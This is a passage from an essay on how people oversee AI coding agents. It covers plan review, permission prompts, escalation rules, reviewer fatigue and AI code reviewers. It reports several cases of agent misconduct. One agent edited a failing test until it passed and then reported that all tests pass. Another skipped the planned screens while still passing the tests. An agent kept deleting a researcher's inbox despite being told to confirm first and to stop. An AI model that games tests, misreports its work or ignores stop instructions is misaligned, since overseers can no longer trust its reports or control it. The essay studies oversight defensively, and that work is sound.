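- **Scope:** what the plan covers and excludes, and which code, documents and outside systems the agent could and couldn't inspect.
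- **Assumptions:** what the plan takes for granted, and whether the support for it is code in the project, a named outside source, a check planned for later or nothing at all.
- **Decisions:** what the agent chose, why, and what it rejected, with a flag on choices that depart from the request or affect security.
- **Acceptance criteria:** yes-or-no tests of whether the work is done. Each one names a command for the agent to run and the expected result, or says that a person must judge.

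A Waypoint plan for the reset page might list an unsupported assumption that the customer table contains only customers. A developer who knows that staff also log in through that table could reject the assumption with a click or comment on it. After drafting the plan, the agent rereads it for unstated assumptions, but it can still miss some.

Waypoint treats an assumption as accepted if the developer does nothing. Felder and colleagues chose this because they feared that people would click through required confirmations without reading them. The drawback is that nobody may have read an assumption that Waypoint treats as accepted.

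They tested Waypoint with 16 developers, who each planned two features for a bookmark manager they had never worked on. One feature let users restore deleted bookmarks, and the other let them put lists in their own order. Each developer used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. The researchers counted what the developers asked for or commented on:

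| Subject of the request or comment | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, acceptance criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| How the software should behave | 15 | 7 |
| Clarification of the plan | 17 | 11 |
| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| How to build the feature | 6 | 7 |
| The plan's wording or layout | 7 | 12 |
| Managing the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Approval of part of the plan | 8 | 0 |
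| Total | 83 | 54 |

People using Waypoint put more of their effort into what the software should do and how to check it, partly because Waypoint displays acceptance criteria and prompts people to add more. Even if the prompting is obvious, an interface that gets people to ask for evidence is useful. Some people still skimmed. In 7 of the 32 sessions, they made no requests or comments.

Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Fourteen of the 16 developers took longer with Waypoint. The developers made about 7.3 requests per hour about behaviour or testing with Waypoint and 5.9 without it. Much of the improvement therefore came with the extra time. Developers who spent 18 minutes on an ordinary plan might also have found more to question.

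Waypoint raised participants' confidence more clearly than their understanding. Fifteen of the 16 said it helped them better understand what the agent would do, and on average they were more willing to let the agent proceed. But their scores on a three-question quiz were not significantly different. A quiz that short could easily miss a real improvement, and two of its questions were about the existing code. Still, people in the earlier *Plan-Then-Execute* study trusted almost any orderly-looking plan, and Waypoint's plans look very orderly. Felder and colleagues didn't plant flaws in the plans, so they couldn't tell whether the added confidence was justified.

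### Does slower plan review ease the bottleneck?

At ten plans a day, Waypoint would add about 98 minutes of work. If catching a problem in the plan saves two hours of later repair and review, Waypoint has to catch one extra problem in about every twelve plans to save as much time as it adds. That seems plausible for a new login system but not for a reworded button. The developers seem to have judged it similarly. Fourteen of the 16 said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes, while one said they would use the faster ordinary mode for a small bug fix.

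Waypoint takes an extra ten minutes from the developer who requested the work, while finished PRs usually wait for someone else to review them. Moving work from the reviewer to the author can therefore shorten the review queue even if the total amount of work stays the same. Reviewers in Newman and colleagues' survey wanted authors to do more before submitting, and questioning the plan is one way to do that.

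Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 plans without human help. Every result passed all the researchers' tests of the required features, but so did 16 runs without a plan. So on tasks of this size, neither kind of plan made a measurable difference to basic function.

Waypoint and ordinary plans differed in what the researchers' tests didn't cover. Agents carried out 31 of the 33 checkable requirements that developers had added to Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of 18 for ordinary plans. They also wrote 7.6 new test cases per run with Waypoint, compared with 3.3 with ordinary plans. In one run with an ordinary plan, the agent finished the server code but didn't build the planned web and mobile screens. Its code still passed all the researchers' tests, so a summary that reported only those results would have hidden the missing screens.

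However, Waypoint runs took about 45% longer and cost $4.15 on average, compared with $3.29 for the other workflow. Because the study compared two whole workflows, it can't show whether the visible assumptions, the acceptance criteria or the different instructions to the agent produced the benefits.

Nobody reviewed the finished code, so it is unclear whether Waypoint saves time at the PR stage. It might, because agents attached evidence to all 161 criteria they could check themselves, and a reviewer could look at that evidence instead of repeating each check. But the 16 Waypoint plans also contained 49 criteria, about three per plan, that only a person could judge, and nobody had judged them when the agent finished.

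### Questions that make people stop and think

Waypoint shows a plan's assumptions but lets people ignore them. A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think about something before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two of these, both in the form of questions, on 214 people who reviewed AI plans for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising council minutes. Everyone saw the same five plans, each with a draft based on it, and the researchers had planted errors in three of the five.

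One group chose a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed. Another chose the most critical step and said what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Participants then wrote feedback on the plan and draft. The researchers used this feedback to measure overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI output because of too much trust in it.

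People who answered the assumptions question accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. Only these two groups differed significantly in overreliance. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the assumptions question works better than the "what if" question, but weak evidence that it works better than asking nothing.

Answering the assumptions question didn't add noticeably to the work. Overall mental load was similar in all four groups, and people found answering that question alone less demanding than answering both questions.

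Ghosh and colleagues conclude that people found the "what if" question more helpful than the assumptions question, even though it worked less well. The ratings support this only weakly, because the difference was not significant. Of the 12 people interviewed separately, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the "what if" question. Ratings and results differed more clearly when people answered both questions. They rated the pair as more helpful than either question alone, but answering both didn't significantly reduce overreliance. A company that chose its review interface by asking users what they liked might add questions that do little to reduce overreliance.

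An appendix analysis that adjusts for differences between participants seems to contradict the paper's main finding. It puts accuracy at 33% in the assumptions group and 52% in the group with no question. It also shows people doing better on the plans with planted errors, while the unadjusted results show them doing worse. Since both patterns are reversed, the analysis probably counted wrong answers as right ones. If so, it supports the main finding, but the researchers would need to confirm the mistake.

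An AI model wrote the suggested answers to the assumptions question, and they included its best guess at what the plan assumed. If the question works, it may be mainly because people see that guess, rather than because they have to think. In that case, showing assumptions as Waypoint does might work just as well without forcing anyone to answer.

The results may not carry over to code. In the writing tasks, participants could compare the plan and draft with the source text in front of them. To judge an assumption about the shop's customer table, a developer would have to look through code that the plan may not mention. Participants also saw the question on only five tasks, in a session of about an hour. Developers who saw it ten times a day might stop thinking about it, as they do with permission prompts.

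### What an agent's record can tell a reviewer

Agents usually leave a record of their work, called a trajectory, which lists each step's stated reasoning, the command or edit, and the result. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, compared what such records contain with what reviewers want to know. The record directly answers which agent and model did the work and what instructions they had. On most other questions it gives only part of the answer. For the password-reset page, that might look like this:

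| Reviewer's question | What the record can show | What the reviewer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | Which tests ran after the last edit, who wrote them and whether they passed | Whether any test tries an expired link |
| Did the change need making? | Whether the agent saw the problem before it started editing | Whether the shop wants it fixed this way |
| Could it break anything else? | Whether the agent searched for other code that uses the functions it changed, and how many results it opened | Whether it understood what it found |
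| Why this approach? | The agent's stated reasons and the attempts it abandoned | Whether there was a better approach that it never tried |
| Who knows this code well enough to review it? | Nothing | Whom to ask |

A record of the agent's actions is most useful when it lets a reviewer compare what the agent claims with what happened. Suppose the agent writes in the PR description that all the login tests pass. The record might show that one test failed twice and passed only after the agent edited it. The diff would show the edit but not the earlier failures. The edit may have been right, since tests can be wrong, but the reviewer would want to look at it. A record can also show actions that never appear in a diff.

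A full record is often too long to read during a review. Estes and colleagues propose a short summary in which every item cites the step it came from. A program would confirm that each cited step exists and contains the quoted text. This check would catch an invented test result but not a wrong conclusion from a real one. For example, the summary could accurately quote "12 passed" from the record but wrongly state that the page rejects expired links. The summary would also have to leave out any passwords or keys the agent had read, particularly on a public PR.

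Estes and colleagues haven't yet tested these summaries on reviewers. They plan to give different reviewers the diff alone, the raw record or the extracted evidence, and to measure how often each group approves incorrect changes. This error rate is a better measure than whether reviewers like the summaries, because liking was only weakly related to performance in the forcing-question experiment.

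A record also doesn't make anyone responsible for the code. A reviewer can see from a log which model wrote the reset page, but not who will fix it if it fails next month. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29% of practitioners gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written PR, compared with 15% for a human-written one.

### Grouping changes and splitting PRs

Practitioners in the same survey said that limiting the size of a change helped them trust an AI-written PR. An experiment by Singh and others, cited by Rahman and colleagues, also provides some support for keeping changes simple. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions, and they accepted more incorrect ones when the code was more complex. Labelling the code as human or AI-written had no detectable effect.

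Grouping a large change by purpose can make it easier to review. The 1,000 lines of the reset change might be 600 lines that rename a function throughout the project, 250 lines of tests, 100 lines for the form and email, and 50 lines that create and check tokens. In a diff sorted by file name, the token code could be anywhere. If the interface groups the changes, the reviewer can let the compiler check most of the rename, skim the form and spend most of the time on the token code, which matters most to security.

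Estes and colleagues suggest building these groups from the agent's record, since an agent often reproduces one problem, fixes it and tests the fix before starting the next. Their proposed summary would also list added files that serve none of the identified purposes, such as a forgotten script.

Grouping changes under labels is safe only if the labels are right. One altered line in a 600-line "rename" could switch off a password check, and a reviewer who trusted the label would miss it. A tool can check the label on a mechanical change such as a rename by performing the rename on the old code and comparing the result with the agent's version. Any line that differs needs a closer look. No similar test exists for a label such as "improves login security".

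Splitting the groups into separate PRs, as Scott Logic recommends, also makes each one easier to undo. But reviewers can miss a flaw that isn't visible in any single PR. One PR might create the token table, another send the email and a third accept the link, while each reviewer assumes another PR handles expiry. Someone therefore has to check the finished feature against the original acceptance criteria, even if every PR looked fine.

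### When people need to check only the statement

A formal specification is a mathematically exact statement of what a program must do. If a computer checks a proof that the code meets the specification, a reviewer can read the specification instead of the code.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing programs and computer-checkable proofs. One person reading 150 lines an hour, the rate of IBM's code inspections in the 1970s, would need more than 50 working years to read it all. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that volunteers took about a day to establish that the proof was correct.

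They could do this because people only had to judge the statement and the definitions behind it. The hypothesis is that every point where the zeta function equals zero has real part ½, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. If Lean's definition of the zeta function had been wrong, a flawless proof could still have proved something else. But experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll had described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), the year before the proof appeared.

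Computers did the rest of the checking:

1. Dozens of people compiled the proof on their own machines and got the same exported file.
2. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the proof was exactly the one in Mathlib. For this, the volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement but none of Alpöge's code.
3. Several independently written programs checked the logic of the exported proof. They worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original couldn't interfere.

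*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the checking programs took less than 28 minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without that check, a proof could rely on an extra axiom that assumes the result it was supposed to prove.

The label "checked in Lean" isn't enough for a reviewer to trust a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, discusses 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code. It warns that AI-generated Lean needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases nobody had done them systematically. According to Lean's documentation, a passed check also means little unless the formal statement matches what people intended.

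Checking the proof also didn't explain it. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to mathematicians explaining its new ideas. Software verification has the same limitation, since a team could have a verified reset page that none of its members understands.

### Why ordinary software seldom has a complete specification

Some programs have a short, exact requirement. One example comes from Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*. An AI model converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that the new version satisfies this rule for every input smaller than 1 GiB and every compression level:

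decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The rule means that users always get back exactly what they put in. It is incomplete even for a compression library, because a program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The converted library also passed zlib's test suite, which can check things the rule leaves out.

A developer could write a similar rule for reset links:

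if accepted(link, now), then now − created(link) ≤ 1 hour and not used(link)

A reviewer can check this line in seconds, and a proof would cover every possible link, not just the ones tried in a test. But the rule doesn't require the page to log out a thief who is already signed in, stop the page from revealing which email addresses have accounts, or mention staff. A fuller specification would have to cover the database, the email service and anything else the page depends on, and could become as long as the code and just as hard to review.

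Requirements for ordinary software also change, unlike a mathematical conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis. A shop, for example, might decide next month that business customers need links that last a day. Some requirements, such as a form that customers find easy to use, have no exact definition. In the Waypoint study, about 23% of the acceptance criteria needed human judgement, even though the features were fairly small and chosen partly for their clear requirements. The other 77% relied on tests and other automated checks, which are much weaker than proofs.

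It also matters who writes the specification. Other people had written the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge released the proof, but for a new software feature, one agent might write the specification, the code and the proof. If it left expiry out of the specification, the proof would succeed even though the links never expired. A person would have to read the specification at least as carefully as a plan, but the specification could be far shorter than the code.

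Companies can still use proofs for the parts where the rules are exact and mistakes could do serious harm. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, does this with Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Its engineers write a simplified model of Cedar in Lean and prove security properties of the model. They also run the model and the production code on the same inputs and check whether the outputs match. The proof covers only the model, so confidence in the production code still depends partly on this testing. The shop could take the same approach with the 50 lines that create and check tokens, and leave the form and the email to ordinary review.

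## When should an agent stop and ask a person?

Even a well-designed summary or prompt takes time to read. Asking about every action wears out the person who has to answer, but if an agent never asks, people discover the damage only afterwards. Escalation means passing a decision from an agent or automated check to a person. It is worthwhile when the harm a question is likely to prevent outweighs the time and effort needed to answer it.

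### A rule for when to ask

Let p be the chance that an action would cause harm, L the loss if it does, r the chance that the person would catch it, and c the cost of the interruption. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the person still misses a harmful action with probability 1 − r, so the expected cost is p × (1 − r) × L, plus c. Asking is cheaper when

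p × r × L > c

Suppose the agent building the shop's password-reset page wants to run a command that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10,000 of damage, or $10 of expected damage. Interrupting a developer to ask costs $1, which is about 36 seconds of their time at $100 an hour. Asking is worth it if the developer catches 17% of harmful commands, because it prevents $1.70 of expected damage, but not if they catch only 5%, because it then prevents $0.50. The figures are illustrative, but 17% and 5% are roughly the shares that Anthropic's testers caught early in a session and after 50 or more prompts.

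Even when r is low, the command still has an expected loss of $10, so the developer needs a different safeguard. A backup that cut the possible loss from $10,000 to $100 would be worth $9.90 each time the command ran. A classifier that stopped 83% of harmful commands would be worth $8.30. Improving the prompt could also raise r, since people in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved far fewer unsafe requests when the prompt showed the consequences.

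The rule leaves out the cost of refusing safe commands. If the developer refuses 3% of them and each refusal wastes $10 of work, asking costs about 30 cents more.

An agent that assumes people catch everything will ask far too many questions. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule of this kind in which the person is always right. With the shop's figures, that rule would have the agent ask whenever the chance of harm exceeded 1 in 10,000. If the developer catches only 5% of harmful commands, the threshold should be twenty times higher, at 1 in 500. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes the reliability of whoever answers, in its case a more capable "senior" agent that can take over the job. It also counts the work that handing over would save the first agent, which is a reason to hand over early.

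### How extra questions affect the others

Suppose the shop's agent asks about 20 commands like the one above, and the developer catches 17% of the harmful ones. A cautious manager adds 30 questions about commands that are one-tenth as likely to cause harm, and the longer session lowers the catch rate, r, to 5% for all 50. The new questions prevent $1.50 of expected damage. They cost $30 in interruptions and make the original 20 questions worth $24 less, a loss that a designer would miss by judging each new question separately.

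In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated human review of 125 coding-agent actions, most of them dangerous or hard to judge. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action it saw until it reached a set number of reviews, its capacity. After that, its reliability fell by two percentage points per review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action. The lowest share that got through was 42%, when the reviewer saw 64% of all actions.

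As Turan says, this result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it isn't evidence about real people. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when fresh. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts approved a larger share of the actions they should have refused. Asking fewer questions certainly saves time, but a team has to measure whether it also improves the answers.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests measuring this by planting known errors in an agent's work and checking whether the user catches them. If a developer catches 3 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of r is 15%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 3% to 38%, so a team would need to combine results from many developers. Planting errors also makes danger more common, which may lead people to look harder. The measured r would then be too high for ordinary work, though the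 prompts might also become more useful.

### Sorting actions when the chance of harm is unknown

The hardest number to estimate is p, because serious harm is rare. If an agent has run 3,000 similar commands without an accident, its accident rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). For a command that could do $1 million of damage, with r at 17% and c at $1, asking saves money on average if p is above 1 in 170,000. Ruling out a p that high, again at 95% confidence, would take about 510,000 commands without an accident. By then the developer would probably have switched to a newer model, and the count would have to start again.

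An agent's own estimate of its accuracy may not help much in deciding when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel. The models' average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, but they were right only 75% to 80% of the time. They also differed in caution. GPT-5 nano handed over half of its decisions when it had a 91% chance of being right, while GPT-5 mini handed over half only when its chance fell to 53%.

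Training one model to calculate expected losses made its decisions almost perfect when researchers gave it an estimate of its accuracy. Without that estimate, it made up a figure and chose correctly about 84% of the time. Calculating the losses was clearly easier for this model than estimating its own accuracy, though newer models may estimate theirs better.

It's usually easier to judge how bad an action could be than how likely it is to go wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent asks if its confidence is low, if the action is irreversible or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one of these is enough, so an agent that is wrongly confident still has to ask before doing something permanent. Tools can sort actions by whether anyone can undo them, how many people or systems they reach, and how sensitive the data is. For the shop, that might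 give these defaults:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | Data | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the reset page in the agent's own copy of the code | Yes | The developer | None | Go ahead |
| Empty a test database | Yes, by rebuilding it | The development team | Invented customers | Go ahead |
| Delete old tokens from the live database | Only from a backup | Customers who are resetting a password | Login data | Back up, then ask |
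| Email every customer | No | Every customer | Email addresses | Ask |
| Copy the customer list to an outside site | No | Every customer | Personal details | Block |

Asking only about irreversible actions would remove most prompts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgements, often without seeing the whole task, so the true share could be higher. Reversibility also isn't a sufficient test, because an action that changes nothing, such as reading a password file, can lead to a leak that can't be undone.

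People's tolerance for risk differs too. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions from three points of view. It labeled 45 of them safe when told to be cautious and 87 when told to be pragmatic, though the instructions themselves created some of that gap. Wu and colleagues' survey provides better evidence. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, while the type of work explained only 2%. How closely someone supervises an agent on security work may therefore depend more on the developer than on the stakes. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions together. In their survey, 65% of developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, so a team would start with some agreement.

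### Questions that only the user can answer

Agents also ask developers for facts or preferences, such as "Should staff be able to reset their passwords here too?" The answers are much more likely to be useful than when an agent asks a developer to spot danger. In Kumar and colleagues' study of plan mode, people answered nearly all the agent's clarifying questions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

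The agent may be able to find the answer itself, though, and searching spares the developer an interruption. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this choice. Let s be the chance that the answer is somewhere in the project's records, and a the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

s × a × (1 − a)^k / (1 − s + s × (1 − a)^k)

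If s is 50% and a is 60%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The next search's chance falls to 17% after one failure and 8% after two. At some point, asking becomes better than searching again. An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits.

When several agents share one person, the best order for answering their questions depends on all the questions waiting. Suppose one agent needs to know which time zone a sales report should use, and another needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. It may be better to answer the discount question first if the other agent still has a good chance of finding the time zone in old reports. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimated how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three simpler rules. The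 simulation assumed that the person always answers correctly, so its results are more useful for scheduling questions than for deciding whether to rely on approvals.

### Permission tools that remember earlier decisions

A tool can also reduce prompts by reusing an answer that the user has already given, but it has to decide how far that answer extends. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a tool that controls agents' access to outside services such as email and file storage. For each action, an AI model identifies where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive and what the action does to it. A fixed program then allows the action if all four parts fall within a permission the user gave earlier, and otherwise prompts the user.

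Suppose the shop's developer lets the agent read any file in the login code folder. The agent can then read those files without asking, but it has to ask before it reads the folder of customer exports or deletes a login file, because the permission covers neither. The developer can also write a rule in plain English, such as "never send the customer list to anyone", which overrides any broader permission.

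Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people. Earlier consent covered 41.9% of the agent's actions, so these ran without a prompt. The tool enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote, and the other three were too vague for it to interpret. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred it to ordinary permission prompts.

The safety results come from separate tests. In 984 mostly AI-generated task records, ConLeash flagged 99.4% of the actions that went beyond a permission or broke a rule. The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Of the 1,435 actions in those sessions, 291 crossed a boundary the user had set. ConLeash flagged 278 of these (95.5%), and Claude Code's auto mode blocked six. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that auto mode failed, because it looks for dangerous actions and doesn't track which folder the user approved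 earlier.

Many of the 291 crossings may have been harmless, such as an edit to a second project that the user wanted changed. Flagging them all would still prompt the user on about one action in five. A flag protects the user only if they then refuse the action. If people refused 17% of the harmful actions they saw, ConLeash's 95.5% detection rate would stop only about 16% of all harmful actions. The study of 16 people didn't measure how often they refused harmful requests, so it is weak evidence that ConLeash prevents harm, though decent evidence that it reduces prompts.

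Yan's experiment did measure refusals. It had three groups: people who decided on every action, people who set their own rules, and people for whom an AI model chose which actions needed approval.

| Who decided what needed approval | Prompts per person | Average time spent | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (every action did) | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| An AI model | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
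| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

The rules cut prompts by about 40%, but people blocked far fewer unrequested actions. Once Yan included the time spent writing rules, the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance. In the AI group, the model sent the user all seven unrequested actions, along with three that the task required, and people still approved 46% of the unrequested ones. A model that was better at spotting unrequested actions couldn't have helped there, because this one hadn't missed any.

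Users could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision until the agent is waiting for an answer, though it may feel like a cautious compromise. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

A "never" rule would have worked well for private data in this test because the agent didn't need to read any, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. The others' hesitation was reasonable, since they couldn't know what the agent would need later in the day, and "never" rules in other categories blocked 11 actions that the task required. People may find it easier to set a limit when they can see a specific file or recipient, as ConLeash lets them do. Yan similarly recommends that after a user repeatedly approves one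 recipient, the tool should suggest a narrow rule for the user to confirm.

### Choosing which finished changes to review

Teams that can't read every PR closely face a similar choice about finished work. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used 33,707 agent PRs to build and test a model that predicts which ones will take the most effort to review. The model uses information available when a PR opens, such as lines added, file types changed and description length. A PR counted as high-effort if its total number of reviews and comments was high enough to rank in the top 20% of the training PRs.

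The 20% of PRs that the model ranked highest contained 69% of the high-effort ones. A team that can examine only 20% of its PRs would find about 20% of the high-effort ones by picking at random. Given one high-effort PR and one other, the model ranked the high-effort one higher about 96% of the time, but this fell to 83% on projects it hadn't seen before. Ranking by PR size alone did almost as well on familiar projects (93%) but much worse on new ones (65%).

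The effort a PR takes to review doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A 2,000-line redesign of the shop's product pages might draw 60 comments about colours and layout, while a one-line change that stops reset links from expiring might draw none because nobody noticed the problem. The model would count the second change as low-effort. In the same data, 28% of PRs were merged within a minute, so many of the "low-effort" examples may be changes that nobody read. A team that used the model to decide which PRs to skip could keep skipping the kinds of changes it failed to review before.

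Dao and colleagues intend the model mainly to protect maintainers' time, which is a reasonable use of an effort prediction. They suggest flagging agent PRs with more than 500 added lines and quickly rejecting complex ones that come without a plan. To find dangerous changes, the shop would do better to require a close review of anything that touches logins, payments or customer data, however small.

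The shop could also read a random sample of the PRs it would otherwise skip. If it read 100 closely and found serious faults in two, it could estimate that about 2% of its skipped PRs contain one, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. That estimate would still be a better basis for setting the review budget than the number of comments PRs used to receive.

### Approving in advance or interrupting

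A person can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.)

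Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users have moved from checking each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but users who have switched off permission prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also give agents harder jobs that need more correction. They still didn't interrupt in 91% of turns, and we can't tell from the data whether they were watching. The figures also date from before Claude Code made auto mode the default.

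People mostly interrupt an agent to redirect its work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists five common reasons from Anthropic's study. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five reasons was to prevent a dangerous action, although they covered only 68% of interruptions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, but Anthropic cautions that these pauses may not come at the right moments.

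Approval and interruption differ most when nobody is paying attention, because an agent that needs approval waits, while one that relies on being interrupted carries on. Interruption therefore suits slow, reversible mistakes, and approval suits actions that do immediate damage, provided the person reads the request. Watching an agent can also be expensive. The longest turns in Anthropic's data lasted more than 45 minutes, and at $100 an hour, watching one in full costs about $75, as much as answering 75 prompts at $1 each.

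Neither method works if it depends on the agent's cooperation. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Software outside the agent has to hold an action until someone approves it, and the stop button has to end the process instead of sending the agent another message. Auto mode works this way when it returns to manual prompts after repeated blocks, because Claude Code counts the blocks without relying on the agent.

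For reversible actions, Yan suggests either a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or a way to undo the action afterwards. Routine actions can then go through without the user having to respond. If the shop's agent were about to reword the reset page, a ten-second countdown would be enough. It would be a poor safeguard for an email to every customer, because the developer might be looking at another window when the time ran out.

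## Can AI reviewers take over, and should people still read the code?

Asking people about fewer changes is safe only if something else checks the rest. For finished code, that check increasingly comes from an AI reviewer, a model that reads a PR and comments on it or approves it. AI reviewers respond within minutes, cost little and don't tire. By 2026, AI reviewers were examining more PRs than people were at the company that set out to double its PRs.

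### How much an AI reviewer catches

Basic AI reviewers read only the diff. More capable ones are agents that can also search the rest of the project and run tests. Such an agent could check the shop's password-reset page by requesting a link, using it twice and seeing whether the second attempt fails.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models each review 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. The models could read the original bug report or request and run their own tests. They were told to reject a change only for a missed requirement or a fault that mattered. All 90 changes had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a recheck of the results marked 55 as wrong. The table shows how many of those 55 each model accepted at two effort settings, which control how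 much work a model does before it answers.

| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The reviewers accepted about half of the wrong changes, but these were hard to catch because the benchmark's tests had already filtered out the easy faults. The reviewers raised few false alarms, rejecting about 9% of the correct changes on average. By the researchers' count, about 17% of the agent-written Django changes that pass the benchmark's tests are wrong. If Opus reviewed them all at high effort, about 9% of the ones it accepted would be wrong. That reduction is good value, since Opus reviews cost about nine cents each on average, but 9% is far too high for login code that nobody else will check.

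The true error rate may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have asked for the behaviour that the stricter test checks. A reviewer that accepted those changes may have been right. Without those 32, the study no longer supports its finding that more effort helps. Shen works for Trust My Bot, which develops an AI review gate, so he had little reason to make AI reviewers look bad.

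### Why two models miss the same faults

A team could add a second AI reviewer to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same faults. If each misses a share m, the share that gets past both is

both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 45% of faults. If their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), 20% of faults get past both. With ρ at 0.5, 33% do. If they always miss the same faults (ρ = 1), the second reviewer adds nothing and 45% still get through.

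An AI reviewer can share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. A model that hasn't learned a rule will break it when writing code and overlook the mistake when reviewing. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, tested this on a small scale with five short functions, each breaking a rule from a specialised field. Four review tools, built on models from three companies, reviewed each function five times.

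All four tools found the mistake in an electricity bill every time, but none ever detected that a hospital function broke a rule about which codes can be a patient's main diagnosis. Another function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this in every run, while Claude missed it every time and confidently defended the swapped figures as the official rules.

Tests written for the five rules caught all five mistakes, but they were bound to, because their author already knew where the mistakes were. An accident in an earlier experiment is more informative. Comments in the code had stated the rules, and the AI reviewer was comparing the code with the comments. Zietsman had to remove them to find out what the model could detect without them. Whichever model it runs on, a reviewer that is given the rule can check the code against it.

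Reviewing with a different model can make up for gaps in the first model's training, but not for information missing from the request. Most models' training probably covers the rule that reset links should expire, so a reviewer may flag a missing expiry even if the developer never mentioned it. General training can't cover the fact that this shop's staff log in through the customer table. If neither the request nor the code reveals that, the code and the review will rest on the same wrong assumption, even if the two models come from different companies.

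*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on mixing models. It tested reviews on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a different model raised the share to 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the top outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. The same-model results are also hard to verify because the records of those reviews lack the raw output.

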